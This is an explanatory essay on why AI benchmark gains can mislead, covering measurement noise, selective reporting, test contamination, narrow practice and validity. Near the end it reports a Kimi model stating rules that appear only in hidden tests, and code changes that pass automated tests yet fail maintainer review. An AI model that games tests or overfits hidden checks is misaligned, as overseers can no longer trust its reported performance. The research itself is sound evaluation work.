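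Scores also depend on the computer that runs the test. The AI company Anthropic gave one Claude model the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, with six different allowances of memory and processing power. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the most generous setup scored 6 points higher than the strictest. Under strict limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of technical errors, often when a program briefly needed too much memory. Generous limits also let the model use methods that would otherwise have failed, such as installing large software packages. This difference is not due to chance and would probably appear again, but a reader comparing scores from two such setups could mistake it for a difference between models. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

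### The best of ten equal systems

A single score is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the best of several scores is usually too high. If ten equally good systems take a test, the winner will on average score about 1.5 standard errors above its true level. The table shows how this effect grows with the number of systems.

| Equal systems tested | Average error of the best score, in standard errors | At 70% on 500 questions | At 50% on 30 questions |
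|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 points | 11 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points | 14 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 points | 21 points |

The calculation assumes each system gets its own questions. If all ten answer the same 500, an easy set raises all their scores together, and Wang's rule of thumb implies that the winner will be about 2.2 points above the group's average instead of 3.2.

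The systems can also be ten versions of one model, or one model with ten prompts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) discusses programs that search for good prompts by trying them on benchmark questions. It calls the gap between the winning prompt's score and its performance on fresh data the "winner's curse".

Uneven checking has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher correctly expects a score of 70%, accepts any result above that, and reruns the test after any result below it. If the researcher reports the second score whenever there is one, the reported scores will be 0.4 standard errors too high on average.

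### Phantom gains and losses

An average score doesn't show how results changed on individual problems. If a model's score on 200 problems rises from 60% to 67%, it may have solved 14 new problems and still solved all the old ones, or solved 40 new ones and failed 26 it had solved before. Researchers who study self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, therefore increasingly track individual problems. This gives more detail, but the result on each problem is also a noisy measurement.

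In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much test scores change without any further training. They trained several copies of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, in different ways. They gave one copy no further training but tested it in exactly the same way as the others.

The same model answered 200 problems from MATH-500 twice at temperature zero. Although the model had not changed, six problems went from wrong to right and nine went from right to wrong. If someone had trained the model between the two tests, they might have concluded that the training did more harm than good. On one of the nine, a geometry problem, the two answers were identical for the first 1,523 characters, but the first reached the correct answer of 180 degrees and the second reached 120.

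Most of these changes came from the way servers process several requests together. In a separate check, 16 of the 200 results changed when the server processed 64 requests at a time, compared with 4 when it processed one at a time. Because those 4 still changed, testers cannot remove the problem just by sending requests one at a time.

Taking many answers to each problem worked much better. Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if the model was right at least about half the time. They added a buffer around the halfway mark so that small movements there would usually not count as changes. By this measure, the unchanged model appeared to learn no new problems and to forget one.

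### Problems that seemed out of reach

The same 128 answers gave a misleading result when used to test whether a model could now solve problems that had been beyond it. In the debate about pass@k, for example, researchers sometimes count a problem as newly solvable if the original model failed every attempt and the trained model succeeded at least once.

Xu and colleagues applied this rule to the unchanged model on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. In one test, the model failed all 128 attempts on 25 of the problems. In the next, it solved 7 of those 25, or 28%, without having learned anything. It got each of the seven right exactly once.

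A model with a 1-in-200 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 128 times in a row about 53% of the time ($0.995^{128}$). If the model has not changed, it still has about a 47% chance of at least one success in the next 128 attempts. The rule selects problems on which the model may have been unlucky and counts any later success as progress, but it ignores problems that the model solved once in the first test and never in the second.

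Requiring two successes instead of one removes all seven false discoveries, so the null appears to be zero, but it is higher when more tests are compared. Xu and colleagues had tested the original model eleven times, because each training experiment began with a fresh test of it, and comparing every test with every other gave 110 ordered pairs. With a threshold of two successes, an average of 5.8% of the seemingly unreachable problems still became "reachable", and 13.6% did in the worst pair. One self-trained model had scored 4.8% on this measure, which looked like a small gain over zero but was below the average for the unchanged model.

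Higher thresholds reduced the error further, to 2.3% with three successes and 0.3% with five. But the right threshold depends on the benchmark and the number of attempts. On MATH-500, requiring two successes still gave a null of 12.8%. A strict threshold would also discard real improvements that produced only a few successes. Estimating the null takes repeated measurement, too. When Xu and colleagues used only four of their eleven tests, their estimate of the 5.8% figure ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four.

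They therefore dropped the threshold and combined all eleven tests of the original model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem. For each problem, they used Fisher's exact test to compare the trained model's 128 attempts with this pool. The test calculates how likely such an uneven split of successes would be if training had made no difference.

For example, suppose the original model never solved a problem in 1,408 attempts and the trained model solved it twice in 128. If training had no effect, the two successes could have fallen anywhere among the 1,536 attempts. The probability that both would fall among the trained model's attempts is

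$$\frac{128}{1536}\times\frac{127}{1535}\approx 0.7\%$$

A single success would have a probability of 8.3%, which is much weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues also adjusted for testing 60 problems at once, since some would look unusual by chance. To check the method, they treated each of the eleven tests of the original model in turn as if it came from a trained model, and they found no improvement in any of them.

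### Self-training compared with a stronger teacher

A test can also avoid false discoveries because it is too weak to detect any improvement. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested distillation, which they expected to work. In distillation, a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, in this case the much larger gpt-oss-120b. If the test detected improvements after distillation but few after self-training, its weakness could not fully explain the self-training result.

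The training problems came from the same source, and the amount of training material was kept similar. In one form of self-training, the model learned from its own solutions that reached the known answer. In another, it learned from solutions that agreed with the most common of its eight answers. The table separates the 22 AIME problems that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts from the other 38.

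| Source of the solutions | Change in average score (points) | Improved, of 22 rarely or never solved | Improved, of 38 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, three runs | +13.0 to +15.8 | 8 to 11 | 25 to 26 |
| Own solutions with the most common answer, three runs | −1.5 to +3.3 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 17 |
| Own solutions with the known answer, one run | +1.8 | 2 | 9 |
| No training, eleven checks | – | 0 | 0 |

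Self-training improved the model's performance on some problems, but mostly those it could already solve fairly often. Distillation also helped with problems it rarely solved. A regression that controlled for distillation's larger overall effect still showed an extra benefit on these rarely solved problems.

The evidence is weaker for problems that the original model never solved, of which there were only ten. Distillation improved five of them across its runs and self-training improved two, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The experiment therefore supports a claim about rarely solved problems but doesn't establish that either method gave the model completely new abilities. The test could also miss small improvements. It had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a problem's success rate from zero to 2.4%, and a lower chance of detecting smaller rises.

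Xu and colleagues used one family of models and three short rounds of training, so longer self-training might do more. Their training problems were also much easier than AIME problems. A reinforcement-learning version of self-training improved performance on only one rarely solved problem, but that model left many answers unfinished because it had started repeating itself endlessly.

Comparison with an unchanged model also confirmed that some changes were real. On a larger set of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, an unchanged model typically appeared to learn about 10 and lose about 8. The model that trained on its own correct solutions learned 149 and lost 106, far more than chance would explain, while its average score rose by 5.6 points. In the other form of self-training, the original model answered one question about the binary number 11000111 correctly in 104 of 128 attempts. After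 training, it was right only 8 times, and in one wrong answer it counted six ones instead of five.

### Choices that papers leave out

Xu and colleagues measured how much improvement appears when nothing has changed and the procedure is fixed. But in ordinary research, the people running a test also choose the procedure, and some of their choices depend on the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices such as the model, prompt, randomness settings, number of retries, how a program reads the answers, and the metric. With three reasonable options for each of these six choices, there would be 729 possible versions of an experiment.

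If a researcher ran 20 independent comparisons of equally good systems, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 64%. Versions of one experiment share data and are not independent, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

A researcher does not have to try every version for this to happen. Suppose the old model in the programmer's addition benchmark got 120 of 200 problems right and left 2 unfinished, while the new model got 122 right and left 10 unfinished. The programmer blames the time limit and excludes unfinished answers. The scores become 120/198 and 122/190, and the gain rises from 1 percentage point to 3.6. The decision is defensible, but the programmer might never have considered it if the old model had left more answers unfinished than the new one.

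Researchers have similar freedom in choosing prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They used language models to help write about 40 plausible prompts for each of 11 tasks, and compared the resulting scores with those on a public leaderboard. For most models, the leaderboard scores tended to be above the median of the new scores. One model rose from fifth place to third when it was tested with its best prompts and the others kept their usual ones.

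One would expect this if developers reported whichever prompt had worked best during development, which Kostiuk and Enevoldsen stress requires no intention to deceive. But they did not observe how the developers chose their prompts, and some of the reported scores were unusually low. A developer may also have good reason to use the best prompt, because customers can use it too. The comparison becomes unfair when other models do not get the same prompt search, or when the developer uses the test questions to choose the prompt.

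Researchers also choose which training runs to report. When Xu and colleagues repeated the version of self-training that used the most common answer, changing only the random seed, accuracy on the same 175 problems rose by 4.0 points in one run and fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points in the other two. Reporting only the run that improved would mislead readers about the method, even if the reported result were accurate.

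Chance can also make training look harmful. Xu and colleagues asked a self-trained model 50 questions that it should refuse to answer, and ran the test three times without changing the model. Its refusal rate was 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points lower than the original model's. Only the 11.5-point drop was statistically significant, and someone who had done only that run could have reported that self-training made the model less safe.

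Even researchers who study reliability can make choices that affect their conclusions. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a project that ranked eight versions of language models by how consistently they answered, then checked whether the ranking itself was consistent. The full ranking did not hold up. Four other results depended on undocumented choices, including how long to wait before counting a slow model as unavailable.

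### The comparison with psychology

Psychologists faced this problem earlier. In 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed that undisclosed flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data could greatly increase the rate of false positives. Over the following years, researchers repeated published psychology experiments and could not reproduce many of the findings. This became known as the replication crisis.

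*The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compared the errors that critics had identified in social psychology with those in machine learning. The table gives some of the closest parallels.

| | Social psychology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Result that helps a paper get published | A statistically significant effect | A better score than the best earlier system |
| Choices made after seeing results | How to transform the data or which outliers to remove | How to filter the data or which performance measure to use |
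| Weak comparisons | Small samples and noisy measurements | Too few runs or test items to detect a small difference |
| What papers leave out | Other analyses the researchers tried | How many models they trained, and the failures |
| Claims that are too broad | "People" behave in a certain way | A model has "reading comprehension" |

Machine learning researchers may also tune a new method carefully and an older one hardly at all, and the poor baseline can then produce a gain. Hullman and colleagues describe work on a type of image-generating system in which most of the claimed differences between versions disappeared once all of them had received enough tuning.

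The comparison shows that the same mechanisms exist in both fields, but not that the same share of findings is wrong. Hullman and colleagues reviewed arguments from hundreds of papers and did not measure how often published gains were false. They also wrote before most current language models existed and focused on systems that sort data into categories. Some evidence suggests that machine-learning results can be more reliable than the comparison implies. For example, the ranking of models on ImageNet held when they were tested on new photographs. Large gains on large benchmarks are also hard to explain by chance, since a 20-point rise on 500 questions is several times the 95% margin of error.

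In some ways, errors are harder to find in machine learning. Hullman and colleagues point out that benchmark designers rarely specify the population their questions come from, so a critic may be unable to draw a comparable new sample. Few outsiders can afford to retrain a large model to see whether a gain depended on one lucky run.

AI researchers can measure part of the improvement that appears when nothing has changed far more easily than psychologists can, because taking a test does not change a model with fixed weights. Xu and colleagues spent about $340 of their $3,171 computing budget on testing unchanged models, and the starting points of their training experiments gave them more such tests at no extra cost.

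## Does a gain carry over to problems the model has not seen?

A gain that clearly exceeds the null is unlikely to be luck, but the model may have made it on problems that were in its training data. This can happen without cheating, because people post, translate and discuss test questions on web pages that developers use for training, and developers add practice problems written by other models. How well a gain predicts performance on new problems depends on how closely the training material resembled the test.

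### Copies, rewordings and practice

Suppose one problem in the programmer's addition benchmark is 347 + 285. If the training data contain an exact copy with its answer, the model can memorise "632" without adding anything. The data may instead contain a reworded version, such as a story about someone who owns 285 stamps and buys 347 more. This is soft contamination, because the content matches but the wording does not. The model may recognise the problem and recall the answer, or it may learn something about how to solve such problems. The data may also contain thousands of other three-digit sums and none from the test. Training on those sums raises the score by making the model better at this type of task, whether or not it gets better at anything else.

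In a 2024 paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt called this kind of practice "training on the test task". It is not contamination in the strict sense, since no test item has leaked. Similarly, teachers give pupils past papers to practise on, though they would disqualify a pupil for seeing the exam in advance. But a pupil who has worked through fifty past papers will probably beat an equally able pupil who has seen none, so their marks are hard to compare.

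*ConStat* (2024) describes how to tell these cases apart by comparing a model's score on a benchmark with its scores on a reworded version and on newly generated problems of the same kind. A model that has memorized only the wording should do worse on the reworded version, while one that has memorized the individual problems should do worse on the new ones.

Developers usually look for leaks by matching strings of words. The K2-Horizon developers, for example, searched their training data for any run of eight words or word pieces that also appeared in a benchmark item. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports matches in no more than 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data. The developers acknowledge that this search cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

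*Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, a research proposal by Leech, gives an example of a reworded question that text matching would miss. "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" means the same as "Name the artist behind the portrait known as La Gioconda", but the only word they share is "the". A language model could spot the match, but Leech argues that developers cannot afford to run one over a training set of around 40 trillion tokens. A low rate of text matches is therefore good evidence that exact copies are rare, but almost no evidence about how common rewordings are.

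### Models that recite the test

Exact copies of test questions still get into training data. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four public base models (models that have had pretraining only) on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often wrote the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. In one programming problem, it also reproduced a typo, "examble".

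Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched. By this rule, ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of a school science test called OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A DeepSeek model reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and less than 1% of GSM8K.

They then recalculated each model's average, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last among the four models. The DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points.

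Marking every recited item wrong is too harsh, because a model might have solved some of those problems anyway. It lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to under 4%, which is not a plausible measure of its programming ability. According to the published percentages, ERNIE solved about 92% of the GSM8K problems it had recited and 87% of those it had not. On OpenBookQA the figures were 99% and 97%. Seeing the problems in training may therefore have added only a few points on these two tests. But ERNIE may also have seen the problems it did not recite, in which case the comparison hides most of the effect.

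Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, give a formula that makes the missing information explicit. Their estimate of the score that a model would have had without the leak is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p_i\,q_i + (1-p_i)\,y_i\right]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that item $i$ leaked, $q_i$ is the probability that the model would have got it right anyway, and $y_i$ is 1 if the model did get it right and 0 if not. Suppose 80 of 100 questions leaked, and a model answers 76 of those and 17 of the other 20 correctly. Its raw score is 93. If it could have solved none of the leaked questions by itself ($q_i = 0$), the corrected score is 17. If it would have solved 85% of them, as it did with the clean ones, the corrected score is 85. The answer depends almost entirely on $q_i$, and clean questions are a poor guide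 to it if the harder questions were more likely to leak.

### A leak that looked like ordinary progress

Soft contamination is harder to notice. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes an accidental case in the training of Soofi S, a language model. Its developers had built a practice set by paraphrasing training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, has no training questions, but its publishers' files carry the default label "train". The developers' program relied on that label and put paraphrased GPQA test questions into the training data, in English and German.

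During the later part of training, the model's score on GPQA's "Diamond" subset rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The developers were monitoring many benchmarks and would have investigated a sudden jump, but the score climbed gradually, and HumanEval rose by more (18.3 points) over the same period. The developers learned of the leak only after outsiders read the published training data, and then withdrew their GPQA results.

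Nobody knows how much of the 11-point gain came from the leak, since the model was also improving on other tests. The gain was about the size people expected, so nobody had a reason to look further. This resembles the habit of checking disappointing results more closely than pleasing ones, but the leak could have been missed without any bias. The developers concluded that a leak like this produces a curve that looks the same as one from real improvement, so even a hostile reader of the scores would have missed it.

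### How many copies it takes

Leaking test problems into a model's training data does not always raise its score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained dozens of small language models on web text containing 0 to 3,162 added copies of the MATH benchmark's test set of 5,000 competition problems.

With up to 10 copies, the models did about as badly as those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Either change brought the scores back to nearly zero, so the models had memorized the text and learned no mathematics they could use on other problems.

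Reciting a long solution is also fragile, because one wrong word can lead the model away from the memorized text. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, scores roughly halved for lightly contaminated models but fell up to 40-fold for heavily contaminated ones.

The threshold of 100 copies should not be applied to current commercial models, because the largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Without contamination, the models in the experiment could solve hardly any MATH problems, so they had little existing skill that the copies could improve. The timing of the copies may also matter. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) examines a forecasting model in which eight copies within one pass through the data left a detectable trace, while one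 copy seen in each of ten passes did not. The two cases used different data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What rewordings teach

A separate question is whether a model learns more from reworded test items than from exact copies. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) warned that training examples written by AI models could contain reworded test items, and reported finding some. The most detailed study since then is *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), which was possible because the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, had published its training data.

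Spiesberger and colleagues converted all the material used after pretraining into lists of numbers that represent meaning. They searched for the closest matches to each test item and had a language model judge which were equivalent. Although the Olmo team had worked hard to remove duplicates, the data contained equivalents for 76% of the test problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The data also contained equivalents for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, and exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic.

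These figures probably understate the problem, because the search did not cover the full pretraining data. They are no reason to think Olmo 3 is worse than other models. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that concluding this would punish the one team that let others search its training data.

The researchers then gave Olmo 3 extra training on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see how far any gain would spread. The MuSR problems in the table are all murder mysteries, and the researchers had found no equivalents of them when they searched Olmo 3's data.

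| Extra training material | Score before | Practised half | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, reworded | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
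| MBPP, reworded | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, practice helped the model just as much with mysteries it had not practised. It had evidently learned something about MuSR mysteries beyond the individual answers, yet it did no better on True Detective, a different set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation. A tester who kept half of MuSR hidden would have seen a gain of about 20 points on that half and could easily have concluded that the model had become better at reasoning, a mistake that human projection makes more tempting.

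The other two benchmarks gave mixed results. Training on paraphrased logic puzzles hardly helped, and training on a version that also shuffled and substituted parts of the puzzles lowered the score by almost 9 points. But training on reworded Python tasks raised the score on HumanEval by nearly 12 points, so that gain did carry over to another benchmark. The flat result on True Detective is weak evidence that gains don't carry over, because Olmo 3 scored near chance there and an improvement might not have shown up in its score.

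When the extra training material closely resembled the test items but was not equivalent to them, scores on MuSR and MBPP barely changed and the ZebraLogic score fell, so training on the same topic was not enough to produce the gains.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic proportion of equivalent examples. In the Olmo data, about 4 in 10,000 training examples were equivalent to any given MBPP problem. To match this rate for MuSR, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewordings of 125 mysteries, four for each. After ten passes through the data, three base models scored between 9.9 and 11.4 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than versions trained on clean data. Part of Olmo's difference arose because its clean version got worse. Exact copies worked about as well as rewordings for the two Qwen models, but gave Olmo no advantage on unseen mysteries.

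The amount of duplication is realistic for a single problem, but one in twenty training examples was a duplicate from the same benchmark, which may be more than an ordinary training set contains. The experiment shows that soft contamination can produce gains of this size, but not how often it does.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are "confounded (and so partially shallow)" but not illusory. The gains are confounded because newer models have usually had more training in general and have also seen more equivalents of the test. Both could explain a higher score, and the score alone cannot separate them. The researchers warn against reading their results as a debunking of language models, because that could make people complacent about what AI is about to do.

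### Practice built to resemble the test

Developers can get similar gains without using any test items. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, trained models on artificial data that resembled a benchmark, and found that this could inflate scores as much as training on the test itself. They compare the benchmark with a second set of problems that demands the same ability. If $B$ is the benchmark score and $H$ the score on the second set, the inflation is the growth in the gap between them:

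$$\text{Inflation} = (B_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{after}}) - (B_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{before}})$$

If practice raises the benchmark score from 60 to 80 and the matched score from 58 to 63, the gap between them grows from 2 points to 17. The inflation is therefore 15 points, and the other 5 points of the benchmark gain carried over.

Thankaraj and colleagues also rewrote the GSM8K problems, changing the setting of each but keeping its solution steps. Models that had received the narrow practice did substantially worse on the rewritten problems. An audit of 46 publicly available models showed similar patterns.

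Spiesberger and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from material that was merely similar. The results probably differ because the two teams used different kinds of similar material. One team used related text that was already in a training set, while the other generated data to resemble the benchmark. Developers who want a better score are more likely to generate data.

### What happens on new problems

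If most gains came from copies and narrow practice, models should do much worse on fresh problems, and their ranking should change. Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet photographs in 2019. Models scored lower on them, but the ranking held, so the models with higher scores were better at the task.

Results for language models were more mixed. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems designed to match GSM8K. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while others lost little. An old test can therefore overstate one model's ability and measure another's fairly, and readers cannot tell from the leaderboard which scores are inflated.

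The most recent evidence comes from programming. In February 2026, OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems it had released eighteen months earlier. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) lists contamination among the weaknesses that researchers had reported in such tests. A later benchmark, DeepSWE, used original tasks. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 70% of them, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 solved 24%.

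By November, a newer model from the same company, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 83.8% of 89 DeepSWE tasks. Qin and colleagues also tested it on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of those tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. Its score fell to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

Qin and colleagues take these drops as a sign that the models are overfitted to familiar tasks. The scores on the altered tasks also support a more favourable reading. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 68% was still 44 points above the 24% that K2.6 had scored on the original tasks, so roughly three-quarters of the apparent 60-point gain remained. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different test setups and nobody reported how K2.6 would have done on the altered tasks. Those tasks may also be harder.

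The same Kimi model showed a more specific warning sign on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which checks answers with hidden tests. One task is to write a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach, and its instructions don't include how high or low each voice may go. When Qin and colleagues asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that appear only in the hidden test. Music textbooks contain standard ranges, so one such answer could be a guess. But the model stated apparent hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, so some may be wrong.

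Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) allows another comparison between an older set of programming tasks and a new one published in October. Two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 9 and 11 points lower on the new set. Four others lost between 19 and 26 points, although all six had been within 8 points of one another on the old set. One of the four, SWE-2, dropped from third place to sixth. Narrow practice on the older tasks would explain this pattern, but a difference in ability that only harder tasks reveal would also explain it, because Cognition deliberately made the new set harder.

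A recently published problem may also closely resemble older ones. Leech notes that at least 3 of 15 problems in the 2025 AIME had close variants online when the human contestants took it. Researchers had used that exam as the uncontaminated comparison for Qwen's gains from random rewards.

Sharma and Chopra took 80 programming problems that the best models solve perfectly in Python and asked for solutions in five obscure languages, including one in which programs are written as the dialogue of a play. The best result in any of these languages was 11%, and adding three solved examples to the prompt made little difference. The ability to solve the problems in Python did not carry over to these languages.

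Why the models failed is less clear. These languages are deliberately awkward, and Sharma and Chopra accept that writing in them takes difficult reasoning even with full documentation. A good Python programmer might also fail at first, but the experiment had no human comparison group. It also used models from early 2026 or before, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models at the end of the year.

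### Splitting progress into four parts

*AI in 2025*, an essay accompanying an annual review of AI safety research, proposes that apparent progress is a mixture of four things. As a sum, a gain $\Delta$ would be

$$\Delta = M + P + I + G$$

where $M$ comes from memorised test items and $P$ from practice on a narrow set of tasks. $I$ is hidden interpolation, in which a model solves a problem by drawing on near equivalents that nobody knew were in its training data. $G$ is broad generalisation, which would also show on quite different tasks. Leech's proposal, whose team went on to write the Olmo paper with Spiesberger, set out to measure $I$. Its argument is that scores can rise simply because training sets grow and come to include more of what a test might ask.

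The essay's figures of 25% for each part are guesses made "with low confidence", and they reflect ignorance rather than measurement. The essay does acknowledge progress. It finds that, on the three broad measures it considers most reliable, AI advanced as fast in 2025 as in the whole earlier history of language models.

The shares are hard to measure partly because leading developers keep their training data secret and outsiders cannot reliably infer what it contains. Wei and colleagues tested several detectors on models whose training data included deliberately planted test items. Given one planted item and one clean item, the detectors picked out the planted one at least 98% of the time if it had appeared in the training data 64 or more times. If it had appeared once, they were right 52% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

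Even full access to the training data would not let a developer divide the gain into separate shares for reworded problems and general practice, because their effects overlap. Suppose a model solves 20 more problems than before, 12 of them had rewordings in its training data, and general practice would have been enough for 8 of those 12. A developer who removed only the rewordings would see the gain shrink by 4 problems and put their share at 20%. A developer who trained on only the rewordings might see a gain of 12 and put their share at 60%. Both would have measured correctly, and their answers differ because either kind of training would have been enough for those 8 problems.

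The shares must also vary from one benchmark to another. In the Olmo experiments, the same kind of training produced a gain that carried over to a related benchmark in programming, a gain limited to the practised benchmark in murder mysteries, and no gain in logic puzzles. Researchers also have no agreed line between narrow and broad gains. If a model practises on MBPP and improves on HumanEval, one researcher may count the improvement under $P$ because both benchmarks consist of short Python tasks, while another may count it under $G$ because the problems are different.

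For a single model and benchmark, a developer could better judge whether a gain carries over by training the model twice, once on the full data and once with every equivalent of the test questions removed. Spiesberger and colleagues made this comparison on a small scale by adding duplicates to clean data. For a leading model, the developer would have to pay for a second training run, and would first need a filter that recognises equivalents even when they are worded differently, such as "La Gioconda" for "the Mona Lisa".

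## Does a gain carry over to the ability the benchmark is named after?

A model can get better at new problems like those in a benchmark without gaining the ability that the benchmark is named after. For example, a model that improves at addition by learning to carry digits may be no better at checking a proof. To find out whether the improvement extends to mathematical reasoning, a researcher would need a definition of that ability and another way to measure it, and many benchmarks lack one or the other.

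### What designers offer in support of a name

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how designers of language-model benchmarks justify their claims. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts checked these and kept 445. For each benchmark, an expert recorded the ability it was supposed to measure, the tasks, the scoring method and the evidence that connected them.

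| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Required answers in a special format, such as computer-readable lists | 21.1% |
| Used statistical tests or margins of error to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

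Even among the benchmarks with a definition, nearly half (47.8%) defined a concept that experts understand in different ways, such as "harmlessness". Two designers can therefore build different tests under the same name, and a gain on one may not appear on the other.

Missing evidence does not prove that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgements, and when two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out tests that companies released without publishing them at a conference, so its percentages may not apply to the benchmarks in today's product announcements.

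GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems. Its designers said clearly what the problems were, wrote new ones and compared models over several runs. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths. But the designers also described it as a way to probe informal reasoning, and each problem requires reading, arithmetic and logic at once. A model could gain ten points by reading the questions more carefully, with no improvement in its logic. Testing each skill separately would show which had improved.

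Inferring professional ability from an exam score is a larger leap. Passing exams is a small part of a doctor's work, yet people may credit a model with a doctor's expertise because it does well on multiple-choice medical questions. *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the review, gives this example.

### Code that passes the tests

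Software is a good field for checking whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after, because people already decide every day whether code is good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a user's report of a fault and the code from before the fault was fixed, then writes a change. A program runs tests that should pass only if the fault is gone, and others that check whether the change broke something else. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) would also read the change before accepting it.

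In March 2026, METR published a study that added this step. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know which changes people had written.

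They accepted only 68% of the human changes. Maintainers disagree about style, and some rejected code that their own project already contained. Even a perfect AI programmer would therefore have fallen well short of 100%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{share of AI changes accepted}}{0.68}$$

If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%. METR counted every change that failed the automated tests as a rejection.

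On average, acceptance was 24 points below the automated score with the adjustment and 35 points below it without. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and would have satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

The human rate of 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, which would put the gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject good AI code about as often as good human code. Neither problem seems large enough to remove the gap. The gap was also about as large when METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

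Some of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not fix the bug, or broke other code in ways the tests missed.

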